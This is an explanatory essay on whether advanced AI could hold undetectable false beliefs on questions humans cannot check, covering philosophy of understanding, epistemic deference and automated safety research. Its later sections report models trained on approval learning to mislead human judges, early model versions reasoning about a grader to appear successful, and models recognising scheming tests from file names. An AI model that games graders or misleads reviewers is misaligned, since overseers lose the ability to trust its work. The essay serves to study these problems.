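# Could advanced AI be more mistaken than humans about questions beyond human understanding, and how would anyone find out?

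## What does it mean to be wrong about something no human can understand?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions that their users could not answer themselves. Usually somebody can still check the result, for example by running code the model wrote. But some researchers plan to use AI systems to help judge whether more powerful successors are safe, and some writers would like their help with ethics. A system could reason skillfully about such questions, report its conclusion honestly, and still be wrong without anyone noticing.

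Advanced AI systems might share false beliefs about questions that humans cannot evaluate, and their own intelligence might not expose those errors. This possibility conflicts with the common presumption that a more capable mind holds truer beliefs. AI safety researchers have worked on the practical side of this problem, while philosophers were arguing about the limits of human understanding long before these systems existed. The two groups use words like "understand", "believe" and "mistaken" rather differently, so these words need definitions first.

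### Three grades of question

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Suppose an AI system writes a million-line proof of a theorem that no mathematician could have proved. Nobody will read the whole proof, but a proof-checking program can test each line against the rules of logic. A question is *checkable* if observation, calculation or proof can confirm or refute a proposed answer, whether or not a human could have found that answer.

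The safety of a new AI system is a harder case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the end product of safety research as an overall estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers cannot settle this by putting the system where it could do serious harm and waiting, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models. A reader can verify that each experiment ran as described, but has to judge how much the experiments together reveal about the system's future behaviour. Ten experiments that all rest on one assumption about how language models work are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The overall estimate can therefore be badly misleading even if no single paper contains an error. Such a question is *partly checkable*,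 meaning that people can judge some of the steps or consequences, but no one can check the answer as a whole.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned only with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people also make systematic errors. Recognising a bus in a photograph does not belong in this class, because nearly everyone gets it right even though few could write down the criteria.

A question is *uncheckable* if no available observation, proof or human judgement can settle whether an answer to it is right. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the dispute between the A-theory and the B-theory of time. On the A-theory, the present is an objective feature of the world, and it moves. On the B-theory, events are only earlier or later than one another, and "now" refers to the speaker's time just as "here" refers to the speaker's place. Clocks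 would read the same either way. Bentham's Bulldog does not conclude that such questions are unknowable, and points out that people take themselves to know many things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe.

Questions can also change grade. Astronomers first inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope. People may also disagree about a question's grade. Some philosophers hold that moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, and if they are right, ethics is more checkable than it looks.

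### Does anything lie permanently beyond human understanding?

The best-known case for permanent limits on human understanding comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory when its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A monkey may be able to grasp things a rat cannot, and a human things a monkey cannot, and McGinn sees no reason why the series should end with humans. His own candidate for a closed question is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain it, but people can observe only their conscious states through introspection, not the link to the brain, and he doubts that humans have any other way to find that link. A mind may still recognize a problem that it is closed to solving, as children often do when they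 see that something needs explaining but cannot frame the explanation.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) replies to McGinn by distinguishing two senses of "understand". In one sense, people understand a part of the world when they have an accurate theory of it. In the other, they understand a theory when it makes intuitive sense to them. In quantum mechanics, for example, physicists can describe a particle in superposition and calculate accurately with the description, though perhaps no human can picture what it describes. McGinn's evidence is largely that people are baffled, which shows at most that the true theory would feel strange.

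Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, add that writing, mathematics, instruments and other people's brains extend what a person can represent. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reasonably concluded that humans, having evolved for slow speeds and weak gravity, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have changed little since. Anyone who claims that a question is beyond human understanding must therefore show that no combination of tools, including future ones, would help. Boudry and colleagues expect human inquiry to slow down gradually without ever reaching a hard limit.

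This succeeds as a reply to McGinn, who has not met that burden. It does not show that nothing is closed, and both papers concede this. The reply also depends on testable predictions, which matters a good deal for AI. Physicists trust a theory they cannot picture because its predictions keep coming true. Without such predictions, there is little reason to trust a theory nobody can grasp except the reliability of whoever produced it. An AI system might well be the next tool in the series, but people who use it on uncheckable questions cannot test it on those questions.

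Less encouragingly, Vlerick and Boudry's distinction also implies that people can fully understand a false theory. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, made sense to those who learned it. So humans can be wrong about a question even when its true explanation is beyond them, as long as they can pose the question.

### What an AI system believes

A system can produce a false output without being mistaken, because a mistake requires a belief. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string together likely words without representing anything, and have noted that the same model may give different answers to different users. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that internal states that play the role of beliefs could still arise as a by-product of training, and that whether they do is largely an empirical question.

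*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests empirically whether language models have beliefs. It starts from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if assuming that it acts rationally on them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, which were screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From one group of answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Predictions for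 weaker models were much less accurate.

That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for the best systems, at least on yes-or-no matters of fact. It is weak evidence about metaphysics, where a model's answers may well change with the wording. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) allow for the possibility that a model has no belief about a fact. They ask the model about the fact three times in a neutral way, add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. A system with no belief on a question is not mistaken about it, whatever answer it gives.

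### Lies, sincere errors and noise

Ren and colleagues designed their test to separate lying from inaccuracy. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally, but puts 4 per cent in a press release because the user wants good news, has lied. A model that answers 4 per cent every time, even under no pressure, has made a *sincere error*, meaning that it represents a false answer as true. Across 27 models, most of them now old, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

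Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this distinction mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. A sincere error is an honest answer that is not true. They prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system that is in a position to guess correctly will be truthful whenever it is honest, so it makes no sincere errors. But the proof assumes that the system's model has the same variables as the world and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. Both assumptions are in doubt for questions that human concepts cannot capture.

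Their framework also reveals an awkward case between deliberate deception and sincere error. Suppose developers reward a system for judging computer code the way a human engineer would. It may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, and so approve code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues class this as dishonest because the system does not report its best guess, even if it does not intend to deceive. To the user, it looks just like a sincere error.

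A sincere error may be a one-off or it may recur. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to models many times over, usually at least 30, and split the errors using a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

On a multiple-choice test, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to pick different answers on different attempts. Repeating the test and taking the most common answer reduces only the errors due to variance. If a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60 per cent of independent runs, the majority verdict of 101 runs will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If it gives the wrong answer on every run, the majority will be wrong however many runs there are. Errors that recur in the same direction are *systematic*, and a *blind spot* is a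 whole class of questions on which a mind makes systematic errors without noticing.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. If that is right, failures on hard problems would look more like noise than like fixed false beliefs, which would be good news here. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that answers also vary when a question is ambiguous or when the model is indifferent between the options. They also report that, on Hägele and colleagues' own data, most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' probability judgements obey the laws of probability. Two frontier models came close, within about 2 percentage points on average, while others had inconsistencies that survived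 rewording and that further sampling would not remove.

Separating error into bias and variance requires a known correct answer, or *ground truth*, because bias is a distance from the truth. When a question can't be checked, an observer can see only how much a system's answers vary. If the system always gives the same answer, the observer can't tell from that consistency whether it knows the answer or is repeating the same error.

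### More mistaken than which humans?

A person who cannot grasp a question has no view on it and so cannot be wrong about it, just as a dog has no false beliefs about prime numbers. On questions wholly beyond human concepts, a single AI error would therefore make AI "more mistaken than humans", but only trivially. A useful comparison has to specify what humans do instead of forming a view.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 hard yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Whether it counts as more mistaken than humans depends heavily on the human scores it is compared with.

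| Humans who… | Right | Wrong | No answer | The AI system is… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 50 | 50 | 0 | less mistaken |
| suspend judgement | 0 | 0 | 100 | more mistaken |
| belong to a scientific community, at first | 60 | 40 | 0 | less mistaken |
| belong to the same community, a century later | 90 | 10 | 0 | more mistaken |

Suspending judgement avoids error, but nothing is learned. Whether that is better than answering depends on the stakes. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the AI system's 70 right and 30 wrong answers score 70 − 30*c* in total, which beats silence only while *c* is below about 2.3. People often stay silent on subjects they don't understand well. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* gives the example of someone who makes calculus mistakes and is also likely to answer "I don't know" to calculus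 questions. Earlier chatbots became less likely to decline questions as they improved. "They are answering almost everything these days," the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told *Nature*, as quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*.

Someone who has to act cannot always suspend judgement, though. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if they fail, they are likely to come closer than humans. The second claim compares AI systems with people who already hold moral views and act on them, so it could be correct even if the AI systems are badly wrong.

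The scientific community is the toughest standard only where it can correct itself. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show how repeated testing corrects bad judgement, and add that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. The decisive test of a safety assessment might be the disaster itself. There is no test for the A-theory of time, so nothing guarantees that the community will ever reach the table's last row on that question.

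### Supervising a stronger system

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor evaluate the work of a more capable system. The *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides which answer to accept. These methods usually replace a question the judge cannot assess with several smaller ones that it can. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over an answer, and the judge may need to rule only on the step where they disagree. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement on which experts differ, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose uncertainties are linked. They still think the approach is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. How often that holds for safety research is an open question, and it is hard to say what the easier pieces would be for a thesis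 like the A-theory of time.

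## Should a more intelligent system be presumed right?

When people can't check an answer, they usually trust whoever is most likely to be right. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to superintelligences, systems that greatly outperform the best human minds in nearly every field. His rule, as EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* states it, is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. The people who build such a system will hold some false beliefs, including moral ones, and if they write those beliefs into it, the errors may become permanent. Bostrom therefore thought it safer to tell the system indirectly what people want and let it work out the hard questions.

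The rule only requires the system to be right more often than people overall, so it could still do worse than people on some subjects. Suppose a superintelligence gets 990 of 1,000 hard questions right and the best humans get 700. Deferring on every question is far better than deferring on none. But all ten errors could be in ethics, and people might have done better on that subject. Deferring on everything except ethics would then be the better policy, but people would need to know where the errors were to choose it.

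Whether Bostrom's rule holds also depends on what "superintelligence" means. If the word covers only systems that beat humans at moral philosophy as well as at physics, the rule is true almost by definition. Most of the disagreement is then about whether a system that excels at mathematics, code and science would qualify, which is an open question.

### Reasons to expect good philosophy from AI

Bentham's Bulldog gives three arguments for optimism. None of them yields a number, so the essay's odds of about 60 per cent are a personal judgement. The odds concern only what is possible in principle, not when it might happen.

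Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could do philosophy quickly because philosophy needs little experiment, so AI would not have to wait for slow physical tests. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a player may take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave the open one. People can work out what the player should do without running an experiment. Bentham's Bulldog offers this only as a reason to expect speed. The lack of experiments may even be a reason to expect less accuracy, since scientists also use experiments to find out that they are wrong.

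Another argument relies on how much thinking advanced AI could do. Even if no one today can devise a reliable method for answering unverifiable questions, a vast workforce of AI researchers might. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that there may be no such method, or that finding it might already require the ability to answer unverifiable questions. The second possibility is more troubling, because a workforce without this ability could settle on a bad method and believe it was reliable.

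The most substantial argument is an analogy with people. Humans believe they know that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago, complete with false memories and fossils, though no observation could distinguish the two possibilities. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers also know less obvious things, such as that average utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, is false. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and their philosophical ability was a side effect. AI developers could aim for that ability more directly, so their systems should be able to do better.

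Perhaps humans know such things only because these truths are facts about human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God, and that facts about human attitudes would be easier for AI systems to establish anyway. Some questions may also require consciousness to answer. For example, a mind that has never felt pain might not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious AI systems if this isn't enough.

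The analogy depends on humans having the knowledge, and philosophers disagree so widely that many of them must be wrong. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between, and ask her on waking how likely heads is. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one third. A commenter on the 2026 blog post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* cites people who defend that answer as an example of how easily philosophers get stuck in error. At least one of the two is mistaken about what is known, and neither can point to a measurement that would show the other is wrong.

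Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, so careful reflection from wrong starting points can produce a consistent set of false beliefs. Perhaps an ideal follower of Kant, who judges acts by whether everyone could adopt the principle behind them, would reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, and the two would never come to agree. Bentham's Bulldog "could see things going either way" on whether general superintelligence would bring skill in philosophy, and the essay therefore adds two deliberate plans. In the first, each generation of AI systems grades the next. The second, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, is to choose methods of reasoning by their success on checkable questions.

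### Whether philosophy will lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks AI systems may advance much faster in science and technology than in philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compares philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators of the time painted convincing landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers, because hands take many poses, are often partly hidden, and fill only a small part of most training pictures. The problem was likely to be temporary, since anyone can spot a sixth finger, photographers can take more pictures of hands, and people understand how hands are built. Wei Dai later added that generated hands had improved a lot.

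Philosophy has the same difficulties without the remedies. Good examples are scarce in the training data, experts can't quickly produce many more, and readers often can't tell whether a system's philosophy has improved. Above all, nobody has a good explicit account of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Developers can train a system toward a goal only if they can score its attempts, and the difficulty of scoring philosophy weakens the claim that they could aim at philosophical skill more directly than evolution did.

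Mathematics has formal logic, which specifies what counts as a proof, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of predicting data, which favours simpler hypotheses. A reply to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* points out that both are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. The post quotes Wei Dai as finding it "suspicious" to suppose that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for science and philosophy.

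The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose views the post sets out, thinks philosophy is much less special than this. He sees it as one science among others, as different from physics as physics is from mathematics, with thousands of researchers advancing it in small steps. If so, AI systems that could automate the other sciences could probably automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems in parallel. According to the post, though, Wei Dai is more likely to be correct. Mathematics is probably Williamson's best comparison, since mathematicians make steady progress with hardly any experiments. But philosophers rarely agree on which step of an argument is faulty, whereas a mathematician can be shown the mistake in a proof.

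One commenter on Wei Dai's post asks why AI systems would not become good at philosophy by default, through training on philosophical writing and human ratings. The commenter adds that people would notice if a system were bad at philosophy, as they would with mathematics, and would not hand power to it. This is a fair point about crude incompetence, but it fails if a system learns to write philosophy that readers admire even though it is wrong. The commenter accepts that this could happen but doesn't think the problem is specific to philosophy, since an AI system might also propose economic policies that look good and are bad. Wei Dai replies that countries can probably recover from bad economic policies, but he fears that people might use future technology to lock in their current values permanently, before they are wise enough to see what is wrong with those values.

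Wei Dai says he is "pretty uncertain" about many of the commenter's questions, and thinks the uncertainty itself leaves a lot of room for risk. He does not claim to have shown that AI philosophy will lag, which makes his position easier to defend than a forecast of failure. It is still enough to undermine a general presumption that the more intelligent system is right.

### Being able to reason well and being disposed to

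Joe Carlsmith is less worried about ability in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He works at the AI company Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids the word "correct" because some questions, especially in ethics, may have no answer that every intelligent being would reach.

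Much of philosophy, on his account, extends familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People have moral practices that cover ordinary situations, and then someone asks whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Philosophers revise their intuitions about such cases and their general principles to fit each other. Different ways of doing this may lead to different conclusions about using pigs. People may still care that an AI system uses their way of extending moral concepts, even if that way is not objectively better than the alternatives and they could not fully describe it.

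Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of such reasoning by default, because a system that is better than humans at everything will also be better at working out what humans would endorse. He thinks it will be harder to make the system actually reason that way. This is largely compatible with Wei Dai's position, which concerns a period when systems are better than humans at most things but worse at philosophy. Carlsmith himself says that when systems gain this ability could matter a great deal, because people will use earlier systems for safety work.

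His distinction also affects what counts as a mistake. If moral truth is independent of human attitudes, a system that reasons in an alien way may sincerely hold false moral beliefs. If moral truth is instead what humans would endorse on reflection, a capable system may know the answer but act on some other standard. More intelligence would not help then, because the system's beliefs are already correct.

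People may not be able to guard against this by having the system consult them, as Carlsmith's example of manipulation shows. Suppose a superintelligence has to decide whether a complicated way of dealing with people counts as manipulative. The case may be too complex to explain to any human. Even if it isn't, the system may foresee that people would answer yes to one description and no to another. Its choice of description would then determine the answer, so it needs a sound view of manipulation before it can ask.

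Carlsmith also compares philosophy with other work that is hard to evaluate. No one can grade a long-range forecast today, but people can grade the same forecaster's older or shorter-range forecasts. They can test arguments for the safety of an AI system on systems whose failure would do little harm. Philosophy, and ethics in particular, never provides this kind of feedback. Historians can record that opinion has moved towards a moral view, but that doesn't show the view is true.

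However, people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and, as Carlsmith puts it, "life goes on". The most worrying errors are those that nobody can later undo, such as errors in the rules for settling space. Deferring to a more intelligent system therefore seems much easier to justify for decisions people can reverse.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Someone who decides that an AI system deserves trust still has to decide how much to rely on their own judgement. Philosophers first debated this question about human experts. Linda Zagzebski, among others, holds that an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons. On the rival *total evidence* view, the layperson should weigh the verdict, often heavily, alongside their other reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI systems and defends a version of the total evidence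 view.

The case for replacement rests on track records. Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no diagnostic question correctly in 95 per cent of cases and a doctor in 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI system is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} \approx 0.89.$$

A doctor who overrules the system on a hunch will therefore usually make things worse. But suppose that in a few cases the doctor has noticed something missing from the records, and is right in 99 per cent of those cases while the system is right in 95 per cent. When the two disagree in those cases, the doctor is right about 84 per cent of the time. A doctor who can recognise these cases will do better by weighing all the evidence than by always deferring to the system, but one who can't recognise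 them would do better to defer.

Lange argues that the standard objections to replacement apply more strongly to AI. Users who have seen a system succeed thousands of times may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, but an AI system may show no such signs. And a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict is left with no grounds for their conclusion. This last objection applies better to a program that only labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give reasons for almost any answer, though those reasons may not be what produced it.

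Lange turns the total evidence view into a practical rule. Users should defer by default to a system that has proved itself an authority, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
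- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

As written, the rule is closer to replacement than its name implies, because if none of the four conditions holds, the user defers without weighing anything. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify as authorities, though some programs for reading medical images come close.

### When the conclusion looks absurd

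Suppose an AI system with an excellent record in science concludes that ordinary gardening is seriously immoral because it harms insects. Most people would find this absurd.

On the replacement view, someone who recognises the system as an authority on ethics should accept the conclusion even though it seems absurd to them, because the system's verdict replaces their own reasons, including that sense of absurdity. They may still ask whether the system is an authority on ethics, but the argument from track records doesn't help here, because nobody has been able to check the system's moral verdicts against known correct answers.

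The total evidence view lets the absurdity count. Let *p* be the probability that the user gave the conclusion before hearing the verdict, and *e* the system's error rate on yes-or-no questions of this kind. If the user's grounds are independent of the system's errors, the probability that the conclusion is true, given that the system endorses it, is

$$\frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e)+(1-p)e}.$$

| User's probability beforehand | After a verdict from a system that errs 1 time in 20 | After a verdict from a system that errs 1 time in 1,000 |
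|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

A user who replaced their own judgement with the system's would adopt the figures in the top row, whatever they had thought beforehand. If they instead weighed the system's answer with everything else they knew, the system could err no more than once in 1,000 times for its answer to raise a conclusion they had given a 1-in-1,000 chance to even odds.

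Both inputs are doubtful for the gardening verdict. Nobody knows the system's error rate in ethics, and the user's starting probability is only as good as their sense of what is absurd. That sense is very reliable on some subjects. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that a reasoner who concludes that the Earth is flat must have gone badly wrong. People's sense of what is absurd has been less reliable in ethics, since many once thought it absurd that women should vote.

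The formula also works only if the user's grounds add something. If the system has already weighed the same considerations properly, a user who adds them again counts them twice, and replacement gives the better answer. This point is stronger in philosophy than in medicine. A doctor may have seen a symptom that nobody recorded, whereas an AI system has probably read most of the published arguments about insects, although the user can't know whether it weighed them properly.

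Lange's rule gives clearer advice. Nobody has validated the system on moral questions, so his first condition applies and the user should withhold deference, however good the system is at science. The same goes for uncheckable questions generally, unless success elsewhere can count as validation. The user can withhold deference without rejecting the conclusion. Lange suggests that users tell the system about any reason it has neglected and ask for a new assessment. This works well if the system has overlooked something, but if it has a false moral view and argues better than the user, a second conversation may only make the error more convincing.

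AI developers face a version of this choice when they decide which systems to keep. In an interview with Bentham's Bulldog, the research organisation Forethought warned that people might select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. If developers discarded every system that condemns gardening, they would remove some systems that reason badly, along with any that had discovered an unwelcome truth about insects, and they would have no way to tell which they had removed.

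## Why might a more capable system make more undetected mistakes than people do?

An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than people can still leave more of them undetected if its mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose human researchers answer 100 hard questions and get 20 wrong. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, or 16, and accept the other 84 answers, of which 4 are wrong. Now suppose an AI system trained to win the reviewers' approval gets only 10 wrong, but reviewers catch just 20 per cent of its errors, or 2. They accept the other 98 answers, of which 8 are wrong.

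| Author | Wrong answers | Errors caught | Answers accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 20 | 16 | 84 | 4 (4.8%) |
| AI system | 10 | 2 | 98 | 8 (8.2%) |

The AI system makes half as many errors, but twice as many get past the reviewers. If an author errs at rate *e*, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors and never reject a correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

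$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}.$$

If the AI system gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, reviewers have to catch 55 per cent of those errors for its accepted answers to be as reliable as the human ones.

In this invented example, the AI system makes more hidden errors than people do, but it also gives more correct answers, 90 compared with 80. The ten extra correct answers outweigh the four extra hidden errors if each hidden error does less harm than 2.5 correct answers do good. That may be true for most research, but it probably isn't when the question is whether a dangerous system is safe to release.

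Whether real AI systems resemble the one in the table depends mainly on how many of their errors reviewers catch. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, give five reasons to expect errors in AI-generated safety research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of that research and each generation helps to assess the next. They assume no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

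### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The argument concerns *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, so adding reviewers doesn't help.

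Safety research involves many judgements that are hard to check. Someone has to judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment that produced it, whether a model has really improved or has only learned to score well on a particular measure, and whether the tests cover enough situations. Even work that looks well defined can depend on such judgements. An agent that searches for dangerous behaviour in another model has to decide what behaviour to look for, what situation to build and how to interpret what the model does. Research on making AI systems more capable involves fewer of these judgements, since a benchmark score usually shows whether a change has worked.

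### Training on approval

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. People compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they prefer more likely. A high rating usually means that the answer is right if raters can easily check it. But on tasks that are hard to check, a model's ratings can rise either because it is right more often or because it is wrong in ways that raters don't notice.

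Training could have produced the AI system in the table. Suppose that before training, the system answers 20 of the 100 questions wrongly, and reviewers would notice 12 of those errors. Training removes 10 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, so the system now makes 10 errors, and reviewers catch 2 of them. Reviewers see a large improvement, from 12 errors to 2, but the system still makes 8 errors that they don't notice. Training has removed most of the visible errors that might have warned people to be careful, although it hasn't made the system worse.

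Human researchers also want approval, from editors and funders among others. Bowkis and colleagues say the difference is one of degree, and that continued training on approval could make the remaining errors harder and harder to spot.

An experiment suggests that approval training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of approval training. They then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, even though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the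 reading task and 18 on the programming task.

The models in that experiment were small by today's standards, and the human judges were in a hurry. Both tasks also had known answers, so a developer could have trained the models on correctness instead. The result is therefore best read as a demonstration of the mechanism, and it provides little evidence of how large the effect is in current systems.

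Developers still see signs of this. Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the *System Card* (2026), describes early training versions that speculated about an unnamed grader. One version, asked to add a post to a business's social media schedule, listed what the grader would probably look for and used the list to decide what to write. Anthropic took such cases to imply that the model, at that stage, cared more about appearing to succeed than succeeding. It found no clear instances of similarly overt reasoning in the final model.

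Training a model on human approval may teach it to give a popular answer even when it knows the right one. It could also teach the model a false standard, which would make its mistakes sincere. Suppose reviewers consistently overrate experiments that use many prompts, even when the prompts are nearly alike. A model trained on their verdicts might come to treat the number of prompts as a sign of strong evidence, and would then overrate weak experiments. The reviewers would be unlikely to object, because they make the same mistake.

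### Choosing the best of many

Picking the highest-scoring option can mislead people even when the scoring errors are random. Suppose a laboratory has an AI system write 100 proposals for making a model safe, and a judge scores each one. The top proposal usually wins partly on merit and partly because the judge overrated it. So even if the judge's errors average out to zero across all 100 proposals, the winner's score tends to be too high. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

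The size of the effect is easy to calculate when the proposals' true quality and the judge's errors are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Proposals considered | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

A wider search does find better proposals here, but half of the winner's apparent advantage is always illusory, so the overestimate grows as the search widens. A laboratory could correct for this by halving every score if it knew how large the judge's errors were, but it has no good way to find out how large they are on questions where nobody can check the answers.

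Searching through more proposals may also make a bad choice more likely. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 has a serious flaw that earns it the highest possible score. A laboratory that picks the highest-scoring of 10 proposals has a 1 per cent chance of picking a flawed one. With 1,000 proposals the chance is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. Approval training doesn't choose from a list, but it also favours whatever scores best among a very large number of attempts, so a flaw that raters consistently reward will eventually turn up.

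### Mistakes that reviewers don't expect

Reviewers learn what to look for from the mistakes people make. AI agents work differently enough from people that some of their mistakes will be unfamiliar, and reviewers may overlook even those that would be easy to correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it can infer the test's purpose and may behave accordingly. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would think to check.

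This seems the easiest of the five problems to reduce, at least for any one kind of mistake. Once someone has noticed the file name, reviewers can check file names every time. But someone has to find each kind of mistake first, and new models may make new kinds.

### Many papers from one source

Ten copies of one model might all make the same mistake, whereas ten human research teams might make different ones. Copies have identical internal settings, and even separately built models often learn from similar data by similar methods. Agents trained against the same automated grader also inherit its biases. Bowkis and colleagues see this overlap as adding to what already exists in human research, where reviewers share biases and whole fields share assumptions and methods. Researchers can measure how closely different models' errors match.

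These overlaps can greatly change how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Suppose a laboratory starts with a 50 per cent probability that its new model is scheming. Agents then write ten papers, each with a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming become 3<sup>10</sup> to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose that all ten papers depend on one theory of how language models work, that the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that the results are not evidence either way if it is false. The probability of scheming then falls only to about 5 per cent, roughly 3,000 times higher than if the results were independent.

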